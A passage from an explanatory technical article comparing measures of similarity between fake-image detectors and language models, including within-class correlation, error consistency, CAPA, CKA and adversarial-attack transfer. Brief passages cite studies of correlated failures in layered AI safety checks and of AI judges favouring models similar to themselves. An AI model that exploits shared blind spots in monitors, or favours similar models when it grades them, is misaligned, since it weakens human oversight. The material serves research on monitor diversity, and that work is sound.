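Qian and colleagues also treated the raw pixels of each picture as an observer, whose decision variable was the best weighted sum of the pixel values. It correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20, even though a weighted sum of pixels has very little in common with a visual system. The researchers suggest that their computer-generated pictures were simple enough for outlines alone to help separate the categories, and the weights used to tell chairs from cars did show clear silhouettes. Outlines may also explain some of the networks' correlation of 0.29.

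*How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, divides an observer's decision variable into a shared part, a private part and noise, much like the earlier model of logits. But the shared part includes everything in the image that affects both decision variables, and some of that has little to do with how either observer works.

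Input difficulty is probably the most important example. A blurred image has lost much of the evidence that any method could use, so every reasonable detector should give it a logit closer to the middle. Both detectors then give blurred fakes lower logits than sharp fakes, and blurred real images higher logits than sharp real images, which raises the correlation within each class. Very short texts have the same effect on detectors of machine-written text.

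The formula for class separation also works here, with blur in place of the label. Suppose that half of the fakes are blurred and that both detectors average 3 on the sharp fakes and 1 on the blurred ones. Within each group, the two detectors' logits are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The group averages are 2 apart, so the correlation among the fakes is 0.5, even though one detector could be examining textures and the other shadows.

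Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safety checks on AI agents' actions, recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in difficulty is enough to make such versions fail together. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 1% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones. Each version then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as often, even if their code shares no mistakes.

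Differences between items can account for a lot of correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined how language models estimate quantities they can only roughly guess. Different models' average errors on the same question correlated at up to 0.83. After subtracting the model's average for the question in the same run, repeated answers from one model were nearly uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). So what the answers had in common came from the question and the way models respond to it. This could be difficulty or a misconception that all the models learned from similar training data, and the correlation of 0.83 doesn't distinguish the two.

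Wrong labels can have a similar effect. If a real photograph is labelled "fake", two good detectors will both give it a very low logit for "fake". At d = 4, if 2% of the images labelled "fake" are real, the correlation within that class rises from 0 to 0.24. In the study of estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause there. For very accurate detectors, it helps to check the few inputs on which both logits contradict the label before interpreting c.

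If a source of difficulty such as blur can be measured, one can correlate it with each detector's logits, separately for fake and real images. Difficulty should move the logits of both classes towards the middle, so correlations with opposite signs suggest that blur makes the images harder to classify. A shared cue such as unnaturally smooth skin should raise the logits of real and fake portraits alike, so correlations with the same sign suggest that the detector treats blur as evidence of one class. The check is not always this clear, because a detector that relies only on a generator's traces may give blurred fakes low logits without changing the logits of real images, which have no such traces.

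### Adjusting for difficulty with a panel

Researchers usually haven't measured everything that makes an input hard, so they commonly infer its difficulty from how a panel of other models does on it. One model is not enough because, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, its errors reflect both the input's difficulty and the model's particular weaknesses.

For logits, the adjustment can go as follows. Choose several other detectors for the same question, leaving out A, B and close relatives of either. Within each class, put every panel member's logits on a common scale, and average them for each input. Call this average M. Among fakes, a low M marks a hard input, and among real images a high M does. Then predict A's logits from M by linear regression within the class, do the same for B, and correlate what the predictions leave unexplained. The result is the partial correlation:

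c_adjusted = (c − r_AM × r_BM) / √((1 − r_AM²)(1 − r_BM²))

Here r_AM and r_BM are the within-class correlations of A and B with the panel average. If c is 0.6 and both detectors correlate with the panel at 0.7, the adjusted correlation is 0.22. If both correlate with the panel at 0.8, it is −0.11, which means A and B correlate less with each other than their correlations with the panel would predict.

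Averaging logits is better than counting the panel's errors when the detectors are accurate, since most inputs would have no errors to count. This problem affected one safeguard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). It blocked 96% of attacks, and its correlations with the other safeguards fell towards zero.

Adjusting for difficulty with a small panel removes too little of the correlation. In the blurred fakes, difficulty accounted for half of each detector's variance and all of the within-class correlation of 0.5. If the panel members behave like A and B, adjusting with one of them still leaves a correlation of 0.33, while five leave 0.14 and twenty leave 0.05. This remaining correlation comes only from noise in the measurement of difficulty, but it looks like evidence of a shared mechanism.

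A large panel can remove too much. Suppose that A, B and every panel member rely on JPEG compression because they all learned from the same training images. M then measures compression, and the adjustment removes the shared cue that the comparison was supposed to find. If compression accounts for half of each detector's variance, the numbers are the same as in the blur example, including the 0.05 with twenty panel members. We cannot tell these cases apart from the logits alone. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* similarly concluded that its own data were not enough to identify how much of the dependence between safety checks came from difficulty.

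Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied whether language models agree more than expected on multiple-choice questions. They used item response theory, a method from exam design, to predict each model's chance of answering correctly from its ability. They then subtracted this prediction from the model's actual result and correlated the remainders between models. Many of the remainders were strongly correlated when they treated all questions as equally difficult. When they also estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

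Correlated models can look independent after adjusting for difficulty if difficulty is estimated only from similar models. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should resemble each other. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the correlation between the forests seemed to vanish, because this measured only what was difficult for random forests. The correlation reappeared as they added other kinds of model to the panel used to estimate difficulty, including 25 artificial ones that made independent errors. OpenAI's language models also looked uncorrelated when they were the only models in the panel.

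Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the items can explain away any pattern of agreement, so how much to let it explain is partly a judgement. When they added a second dimension of ability for 451 language models, the models split into two clusters, which seemed to reflect who had built them and how, rather than the kinds of question they were good at. They therefore decided not to let this dimension explain away agreement. They recommend using a varied panel, choosing a baseline for reasons that don't depend on the data, and comparing results under several reasonable baselines.

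For image-forgery detectors, a varied panel would include detectors that differ in architecture, training images and, if possible, the kind of evidence they use, such as pixel statistics or the geometry of shadows. If A and B remain highly correlated after adjustment for a large, varied panel, they probably share something that most detectors for the task don't. If the correlation disappears, it could still have come from either the difficulty of the inputs or a cue that the whole field relies on.

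An outside measure of difficulty avoids some of this circularity. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which tests language models on exam questions, uses the share of human examinees who got each question wrong. Disagreement among the models predicted their accuracy better, but using it would have defined difficulty by the models' own weaknesses. The corresponding measure for detectors would be how often people misjudge the same images or texts. But people and models find different things hard. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that the error rates of a panel of models had rank correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 with human difficulty on two sets of problems. A generator's trace that no person can see might be easy for every detector, so controlling for human error rates would not remove all of the correlation that comes from difficulty.

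Adjusting the correlation is worth trying, preferably with more than one panel, to find out whether two detectors share a mechanism. If the second detector is meant to catch fakes that the first misses, the unadjusted correlation among the fakes is more relevant, because a blurred fake that both detectors miss gets through whether or not they work alike.

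## How does it compare with other measures of similarity?

Two detectors can look nearly identical by one measure and only moderately similar by another. For example, two detectors might each be right on 90% of a validation set with equally many real and fake images, and both be wrong on the same 5% of the images.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 85% | 5% |
| A wrong | 5% | 5% |

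If the logits are normally distributed within each class and each detector's threshold is midway between its class averages, these figures imply a within-class correlation of 0.74 and a pooled correlation of 0.90. Measures based on verdicts range from 0.44 to 0.90 for the same pair of detectors.

### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's correlation replaces each logit with its rank among that detector's logits, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and then computes Pearson's r on the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

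ρ = 1 − 6 × ΣDᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where Dᵢ is the difference between the two detectors' ranks for input i. In the earlier example with six images, the detectors disagree about the order of images 1 and 2 and of images 4 and 5. Four ranks therefore differ by 1, and ρ = 1 − 24/210, or 0.89, compared with an r of 0.93.

Spearman's correlation is unaffected by the sigmoid, and it also limits the influence of extreme inputs. Suppose two detectors' logits are unrelated on 99 images, with a standard deviation of 1, but both detectors give a corrupted file a logit of 20. Over all 100 images, Pearson's r is about 0.80 and Spearman's ρ is about 0.03. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar effect. The correlation between different models' average errors was 0.83, partly because of a few questions with extremely large or small answers. Spearman's correlation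 and other robust versions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

However, ranks discard the distances between logits. If a detector gives all real images logits between −5.01 and −4.99, their order probably means very little, but Spearman's correlation spreads them evenly over half of the ranks.

The labels inflate Spearman's correlation too. If two detectors separate a balanced set perfectly and their logits are unrelated within each class, ρ is about 0.75. As the classes move further apart, ρ stays the same, while Pearson's r approaches 1. Spearman's correlation is therefore also worth computing separately for each class.

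### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of inputs on which two detectors give the same verdict:

agreement = number of inputs with equal verdicts / number of inputs

For the pair above, agreement is 85% + 5% = 90%. Joint errors count as agreement because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer. For the same reason, computing agreement doesn't require labels.

Unlike r, agreement depends on the detectors' thresholds, so it is useful when replacing one detector with another without retuning the threshold. But agreement changes only when a difference in logits crosses a threshold. If both thresholds are 0, two detectors agree on an image even when one gives it a logit of 1 and the other gives it 8.

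Accuracy also limits how often two detectors can agree. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the rate of disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. Two detectors that are 90% accurate must therefore agree on at least 80% of inputs, and for two that are 99% accurate the minimum is 98%.

### Error consistency

Error consistency corrects agreement for accuracy, using the formula for Cohen's kappa:

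κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two detectors with these accuracies would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. For the pair above it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, assuming that it responds independently on the rest. Here B would copy whether A is right or wrong on 44% of images. With equal accuracies, kappa is also exactly Pearson's r between the two lists of errors (1 for wrong, 0 for right). It also determines the rate of joint errors, which here is 1% + 0.44 × 9% ≈ 5%.

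Applying Cohen's kappa to the verdicts themselves gives quite a different result. If both detectors call half of the images fake, their verdicts would match by chance on 50% of images, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. It would be 0.64 even if their errors were unrelated, because both detectors' verdicts tend to match the labels. Kappa on verdicts is therefore the counterpart of the pooled correlation, while error consistency is closer to the within-class correlation. A paper that reports "Cohen's kappa" between detectors should specify which version it uses.

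*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency as a way to compare image networks and people. It uses Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and medical researchers already used to compare human raters. Sixteen networks and a group of people sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. With all three kinds of picture, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. Between networks and people, kappa was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with mixed shape and texture.

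Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but work differently. Similar errors are necessary only if the threshold counts as part of the strategy. The earlier detector whose logits were A's plus 5 differs from A only by that constant, but it makes three errors on the six images, while A makes none. The two detectors' error consistency is 0, which would imply different strategies if similar errors were necessary.

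Error consistency also doesn't remove the effect of input difficulty, because it calculates chance agreement as if all inputs were equally hard. In the earlier example of separately written programs, each version failed on 5% of inputs and two versions failed together on 1.7%. These rates give a kappa of 0.30, although the versions had nothing in common except which inputs were hard.

### How thresholds and accuracy change kappa

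Two detectors can have a high error consistency merely because both thresholds are off in the same direction. Suppose they separate the classes as well as the pair above, but their logits are unrelated within each class. With thresholds midway between the class averages, kappa is 0. If both thresholds are raised until each detector misses half of the fakes and flags almost no real images, each is about 75% accurate, the two are wrong together on 12.5% of images, and kappa is 0.32. r stays the same because the logits haven't changed. Computing kappa among the fakes alone would give 0 again.

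Qian and colleagues think shared biases of this kind explain much of the high consistency between networks in the 2020 study. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow categories, and averaging the probabilities of related ones to get the 16 broad categories made the networks favour certain answers. When Qian and colleagues used a newly fitted classifier instead, the kappa values largely agreed with their results from decision variable correlation. Their main comparison used a public dataset of monkey recordings, and the decisions there also came from fitted classifiers. On that dataset, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks and was 0.22 between the two monkeys.

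Unequal accuracies cause the opposite problem. If one detector is 95% accurate and another 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of inputs. Chance agreement is 72.5%, so kappa can be at most (0.80 − 0.725)/0.275 = 0.27, even if the weaker detector repeats every error of the stronger one. Qian and colleagues derive a general ceiling of (1 − g)² / (1 + g²), where g is the difference in accuracy. For a difference of 20 points this is 0.62, but kappa can reach it only when the accuracies are 60% and 40%, and the ceiling for two good detectors is much lower. In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which limits kappa to 0.56, so some of the measured difference between people and networks is due to their difference in accuracy.

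Klein and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers with similar accuracies, or making the task hard enough that the reference classifier gets half the inputs wrong. The second option suits experiments on human vision better than tests of detectors, because a set of images that a good detector gets wrong half the time is unlikely to resemble the images it will be used on. Adjusting the detectors' thresholds to match their accuracies is easier, but it changes the detectors being compared.

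Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval. They randomly draw inputs from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, recompute kappa, and repeat this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, it was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs, and wider when the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When Klein and colleagues applied the method to two published benchmarks, the general difference between humans and networks remained, but many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

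Correlating logits gives a more precise estimate than kappa does from the same data. With 400 images, the 95% interval for the pair above would run from roughly 0.30 to 0.59 for kappa, and from about 0.69 to 0.78 for the within-class correlation. Kappa depends heavily on the 60 or so images that at least one detector gets wrong, while the correlation uses all 400. The extra precision is useful only if the relationship among correctly classified images also holds among the errors. If it doesn't, kappa is more relevant to someone who cares about errors, despite its wide interval.

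### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Error consistency treats a narrow miss and a confident error alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which uses probabilities instead of verdicts. For a yes-or-no question, let uᵢ and vᵢ be the probabilities that A and B give to the correct answer on input i, and let ū and v̄ be their averages. Then

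observed agreement = average of uᵢvᵢ + (1 − uᵢ)(1 − vᵢ)

chance agreement = ūv̄ + (1 − ū)(1 − v̄)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is how often the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its probabilities. For questions with more than two options, the measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers. Chance agreement is then calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options.

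Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two models and two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only for the first question. Both models get the first question right and the second wrong, so their error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because the models' probabilities are rather different and neither model is certain.

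With two options, the formula simplifies to

CAPA = 2 × cov(u, v) / (ū(1 − v̄) + v̄(1 − ū))

so CAPA is a rescaled covariance of the probabilities that the detectors give to the correct answer. The main difference from a correlation is the denominator, which doesn't depend on how much those probabilities vary. This has an odd consequence. Suppose a detector gives every fake a probability of 0.8 of being fake and every real image a probability of 0.2. It always gives 0.8 to the correct answer, so the covariance is 0, and its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is also 0. The correlation of the two sets of logits is 1.

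Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is always below 1 and approaches 1 only when the models are nearly certain. They regard this as acceptable because two uncertain models should count as agreeing less than two certain ones. For detectors, though, this property makes a single value hard to interpret. Computing the CAPA of each detector with itself would show how much of a low value comes from uncertainty.

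Halving all of B's logits makes B less confident, which generally changes CAPA but not r. The compression of probabilities near 0 and 1 also affects CAPA. For a yes-or-no question, replacing the probabilities with plain verdicts turns CAPA into error consistency.

### Do better language models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors. In a preliminary check, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

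Nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it. After controlling for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still 0.35 to 0.65. This is some evidence that CAPA captures more than accuracy, although the researchers say they haven't established causation.

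Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer from both / questions that both get wrong

They applied it to the answers on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
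| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

All pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would have if they had picked their wrong answers at random. Two HELM models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

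In a regression, models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, where this information was available. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after controlling for these factors. Kim et al. and Goel et al. reached the same conclusion with different measures, but both used multiple-choice questions and their sets of models probably overlap.

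Some wrong options are much more tempting than others, so random wrong answers are a weak baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates, for each question, how often two wrong answers coincide among all models outside the pair being compared. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the trend with accuracy. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two models that always find the true answer will be marked wrong on exactly those questions, with the same "wrong" answer each time. Weaker models make many other errors, so errors in the key affect their measured agreement less.

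Measuring how often two detectors agree when both are wrong is useless for yes-or-no detectors, because the answer is always 100%. If an image is real and both detectors are wrong, both must have called it fake. CAPA's ability to distinguish between different wrong answers doesn't help here either. Detectors that also name the generator can be wrong in different ways, so either measure could be used fully on them.

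Kim and colleagues also examined graded scores, which are more like logits. Twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of that correlation probably comes from errors in the human ratings, since each error affects both models' differences.

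This problem is worse when the truth is either yes or no. If two forecasters say roughly 50% on questions with even odds, with independent noise of 10 percentage points, and their errors are calculated as forecast minus outcome, the errors correlate at 0.96 because both contain the same unpredictable outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and concludes that consulting all three models is little better than consulting one. The comparison with people is informative only if the human figures come from similar questions and the same calculation. For detectors, correlating the scores within each class avoids subtracting the label.

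### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common measure of representational similarity. Let X be a table of A's activations, with one row per input and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same for B. The linear version is

CKA = ‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ × ‖Y'Y‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Up to a constant, X'Y lists the covariance of every feature in A with every feature in B. CKA therefore doesn't require the features to be in the same order, or even to be equally many, and rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change it. It lies between 0 and 1.

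If each table has a single column of logits, CKA equals r², so a pooled correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a CKA of 0.81. With more columns, CKA includes features that the detector's final layer may ignore, and it weights each feature by how much it varies rather than by how much it affects the verdict.

CKA and r can give nearly opposite results. Suppose each network has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1, and each detector's logit is the low-variance feature. If the high-variance feature is image brightness in both networks but the low-variance features are unrelated, CKA is 0.9999 and r is 0. If the networks have the same low-variance feature but unrelated high-variance ones, CKA is 0.0001 and r is 1.

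Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this separation mathematically in two-layer linear networks and test it in simulations of nonlinear ones. They find that networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and the reverse. For example, multiplying one hidden unit's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves all outputs unchanged. But if the original network has two uncorrelated hidden units with equal variance, the CKA between the two versions is only 0.71.

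Braun and colleagues also find that networks have much less of this freedom if they must work despite noise in their weights. In the example, an error in a weight applied to the enlarged unit's activation would change the output ten times as much. Similar activations in two such networks may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared task.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes representational similarity as functional similarity on the most demanding task possible, reconstructing the whole input. If two representations are similar in this sense, the same information is available from both for every simpler task. A high CKA doesn't guarantee this, as the example with brightness shows. Even when the same information is available, two final layers can use it differently.

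CKA also has practical problems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the usual estimate is too high when there are few inputs, and recommends an unbiased version for which a value near 0 means no more similarity than chance. This matters for detectors because their underlying networks often have hundreds or thousands of features. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can instead make CKA very low.

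CKA has many alternatives, but Klabunde and colleagues found no representational measure that was generally best across the published tests they reviewed. They conclude that we can't expect functional and representational measures to correlate in general. When two detectors use different networks, CKA is probably most useful for finding where the networks differ internally, after comparing logits or errors has shown that the detectors behave differently.

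| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation of logits | scores | Do the logits rise and fall together over all inputs? |
| Within-class correlation | scores, labels | Do they rise and fall together among inputs of the same class? |
| Spearman's correlation | scores | Do the detectors rank the inputs in the same order? |
| Raw agreement | verdicts | How often do they give the same verdict? |
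| Error consistency | verdicts, labels | Do their errors coincide more than their accuracies predict? |
| CAPA | probabilities, labels | Do they give the correct answer high and low probabilities on the same inputs? |
| Agreement when both are wrong | answers, labels, at least three options | When both are wrong, do they choose the same wrong answer? |
| CKA | activations | Do the networks' internal features vary together? |

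## Can detectors with correlated logits have different weaknesses?

Two detectors can have highly correlated logits and still fail differently, especially when someone is trying to fool them. Whether they share a weakness depends partly on the definition. One definition is that both misclassify the same ordinary inputs, such as a blurred fake. Another is that attacks transfer, so a fake altered to get past detector A also gets past detector B.

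The correlation on a validation set is a better guide to ordinary errors, which occur on the same kind of input. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of fakes, and their logits on fakes are jointly normal. Then 0.25% of fakes get past both detectors if the within-class correlation is 0, and 1.2% if it is 0.5. This estimate will be off if the two logits are related differently on the hardest fakes than on the rest, but anyone with enough labelled fakes can check it.

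Whether an attack on one detector will also work on the other is harder to infer from r. An attacker looks for alterations that change a logit a lot without looking suspicious, and ordinary images may almost never differ in that way. If so, the validation set contains very little information about how either detector responds to such alterations.

### Gradients and small alterations

A detector's gradient at an input lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel's value increases. A step in the direction of the gradient raises the logit fastest, and a step in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. A linear detector's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, whereas a neural network's gradient changes from input to input.

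Suppose an attacker wants A to pass a fake and can alter it by a small step of length ε. The best choice is a step against A's gradient g_A, which lowers A's logit by ε‖g_A‖. The same step changes B's logit as follows:

fall in B's logit = ε‖g_B‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. A step designed for B would lower B's logit by ε‖g_B‖, and cos θ is the fraction of that drop produced by the step designed for A. If cos θ is 0, B's logit doesn't change, and if it is negative, B's logit rises.

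*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives this result for the training loss, a number that grows as a model's answer gets worse. For yes-or-no detectors trained with the usual loss, the cosine is the same whether it is computed from the loss or the logit, because on a fake the loss rises fastest in the direction in which the logit falls fastest.

Whether B misses the altered image depends on the cosine and also on the length of B's gradient compared with how far B's logit was above the threshold. Multiplying all of B's logits by 10 makes its gradient 10 times as long, but B is no easier to fool at a threshold of 0 because every logit is also 10 times as far from 0.

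### Two features with variances of 100 and 1

The earlier pair of linear detectors shows how much r and the cosine can differ. Their inputs have two uncorrelated features. The first has a variance of 100 and could be the smoothness of the skin in a portrait. The second has a variance of 1 and could be a faint pixel pattern. A has weights (1, 3). The table gives two versions of B and the effect of a step of length 1 against A's gradient.

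| | B has weights (1, −3) | B has weights (−0.09, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.83 | 0 |
| Cosine between the gradients | −0.8 | 0.94 |
| Change in A's logit | −3.16 | −3.16 |
| Change in B's logit | +2.53 | −2.82 |

In this example, both detectors give a fake image a logit of 3, and both thresholds are 0. The step lowers the first feature by 0.32 and the second by 0.95, which takes A's logit to −0.16, so A misses the fake. If B has weights (1, −3), the two detectors' logits correlate at 0.83, but the step raises B's logit to 5.53, further above the threshold. If B has weights (−0.09, 3), the logits are uncorrelated, but the step lowers B's logit to 0.18, and a step 7% longer would fool both detectors.

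The two measures differ because r weights each feature by its variance and the cosine doesn't. The pixel pattern hardly varies between ordinary images, but it is the easiest feature for an attacker to exploit because a small change in it has a large effect.

The conclusion also holds if we limit the change to each feature rather than the length of the alteration. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 1, the best attack on A lowers both features by 1, and A's logit falls by 4. The same attack raises B's logit by 2 if B's weights are (1, −3) and lowers it by 2.91 if they are (−0.09, 3).

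### From gradients to transfer

Early explanations of transfer resembled the inference from a high r that two detectors share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that alterations transfer because different models learn similar functions, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). They also thought that the direction of an alteration mattered more than exactly where it ended up.

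Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this should hold. If a linear detector gives fakes higher logits than real images on average, moving any fake in the direction from the average fake to the average real image must lower its logit. All useful linear detectors therefore share this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it can carry over to more complicated models if the models' internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages. When they shifted handwritten 3s and 7s this way, the accuracy of four kinds of classifier fell from over 98% to between 39% and 76%.

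This makes the label's contribution to the pooled correlation somewhat relevant to security. We can learn little from it about how the detectors work, but two detectors that both follow the label may well share at least this weakness. The shift needed to exploit it is small when the class averages are close together, as they are in many image tasks.

The same researchers constructed a case in which two accurate models have different weaknesses. They added a mark to two pixels at the centre of each digit. The two values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this mark, because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values to predict the digit perfectly. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model, and flipping signs at the centre fooled only the quadratic one. Models this accurate have a high pooled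 correlation regardless of their weaknesses, so r would not have revealed this difference.

An attacker can also step in directions other than the exact gradient. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular steps can each keep a share α of the gradient's effect. For example, 25 such steps can each keep a fifth of the effect, and some of them may also work on B.

If the attacker knows both detectors and their gradients are equally long, the best joint attack is a step halfway between the two best individual ones. It lowers each logit by

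√((1 + cos θ) / 2)

of what an attack designed for that detector alone would achieve. With gradients at right angles this is 0.71, so an alteration 1.4 times as large has the full effect on both. With a cosine of −0.8 it is 0.32, and the alteration must be about 3.2 times as large. In the two-feature example, this attack lowers the smoothness and leaves the pixel pattern alone.

The same expression appears in *TRS* (2021), which proves bounds on how often attacks transfer and uses them to train groups of models with fewer shared weaknesses. The bounds depend on the models' gradients and on their smoothness, which limits how quickly a gradient can change as the input changes. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, the lower bound has the form

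transfer rate ≥ C − k√(1 − cos_min)

where cos_min is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The constants C and k depend on the models' error rates and smoothness and on the strength of the attack. An upper bound falls as the largest cosine falls and as the models become smoother. Together, the bounds imply that small alterations rarely transfer between accurate, smooth models whose gradients are at right angles.

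Without smoothness, the gradient at one point can be very misleading. Suppose an input has two features, x and y, and the detectors' logits are

A = x + 0.1 sin(100y)

B = x − 0.1 sin(100y)

At a typical input the gradients are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.96, because the ripples are steep. But the ripples are also small, and neither can change a logit by more than 0.2. Any alteration that lowers A's logit by 1 must therefore do so mostly by lowering x, and it also lowers B's logit by at least 0.6. If x has a standard deviation of 1, r is 0.99, and here it predicts transfer better than the cosine does.

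Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, revised the lower bound to use smoothness at the data instead of a limit that holds everywhere. They wanted to explain an odd finding about adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it. Models trained on slightly altered images are better than standard models for designing attacks that transfer, but models trained on strongly altered images are worse. They argue that this training makes a model smoother, which helps attacks transfer, but also turns its gradients away from those of standard models. With strong alterations, they argue, the loss of gradient alignment outweighs the gain in smoothness.

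These theorems are more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting how often attacks will transfer, since many of their constants are worst cases over all inputs. A single r for a whole test set also hides differences between inputs. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, point out that whether one altered image fools B depends only on where B's decision boundary lies near that image. They trained 100 copies of a digit classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested them on 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digit images. The share of copies that an alteration fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the alterations, but only about 0.02 among alterations of the same image, so transfer depended mostly on which image the attacker started from.

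### When would a high r imply aligned gradients?

For linear detectors, r is a cosine. If each of the two features is measured in units of its standard deviation, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) become (10, 3) and (10, −3), and the cosine between these is 0.83, the same as r. In general, r is the share of an attack's effect that carries over from one detector to the other when the limit on the attacker's changes scales with the natural variation in the data. Such a limit would suit an attacker who can only choose among ordinary-looking images, but someone who edits pixels isn't restricted in this way.

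It follows that r equals the gradient cosine if the data vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, let V be the variance in the direction where the data vary most, divided by the variance in the direction where they vary least. The smallest cosine that two linear detectors can have for a given r is

(1 + r − V(1 − r)) / (1 + r + V(1 − r))

The table shows how quickly the guarantee disappears.

| V | Smallest possible cosine at r = 0.95 | r above which the cosine must be positive |
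|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.44 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.9998 |

The pair with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) is this worst case for V = 100 and r = 0.83. Most pairs of detectors will be better aligned, but r alone doesn't rule out the worst case.

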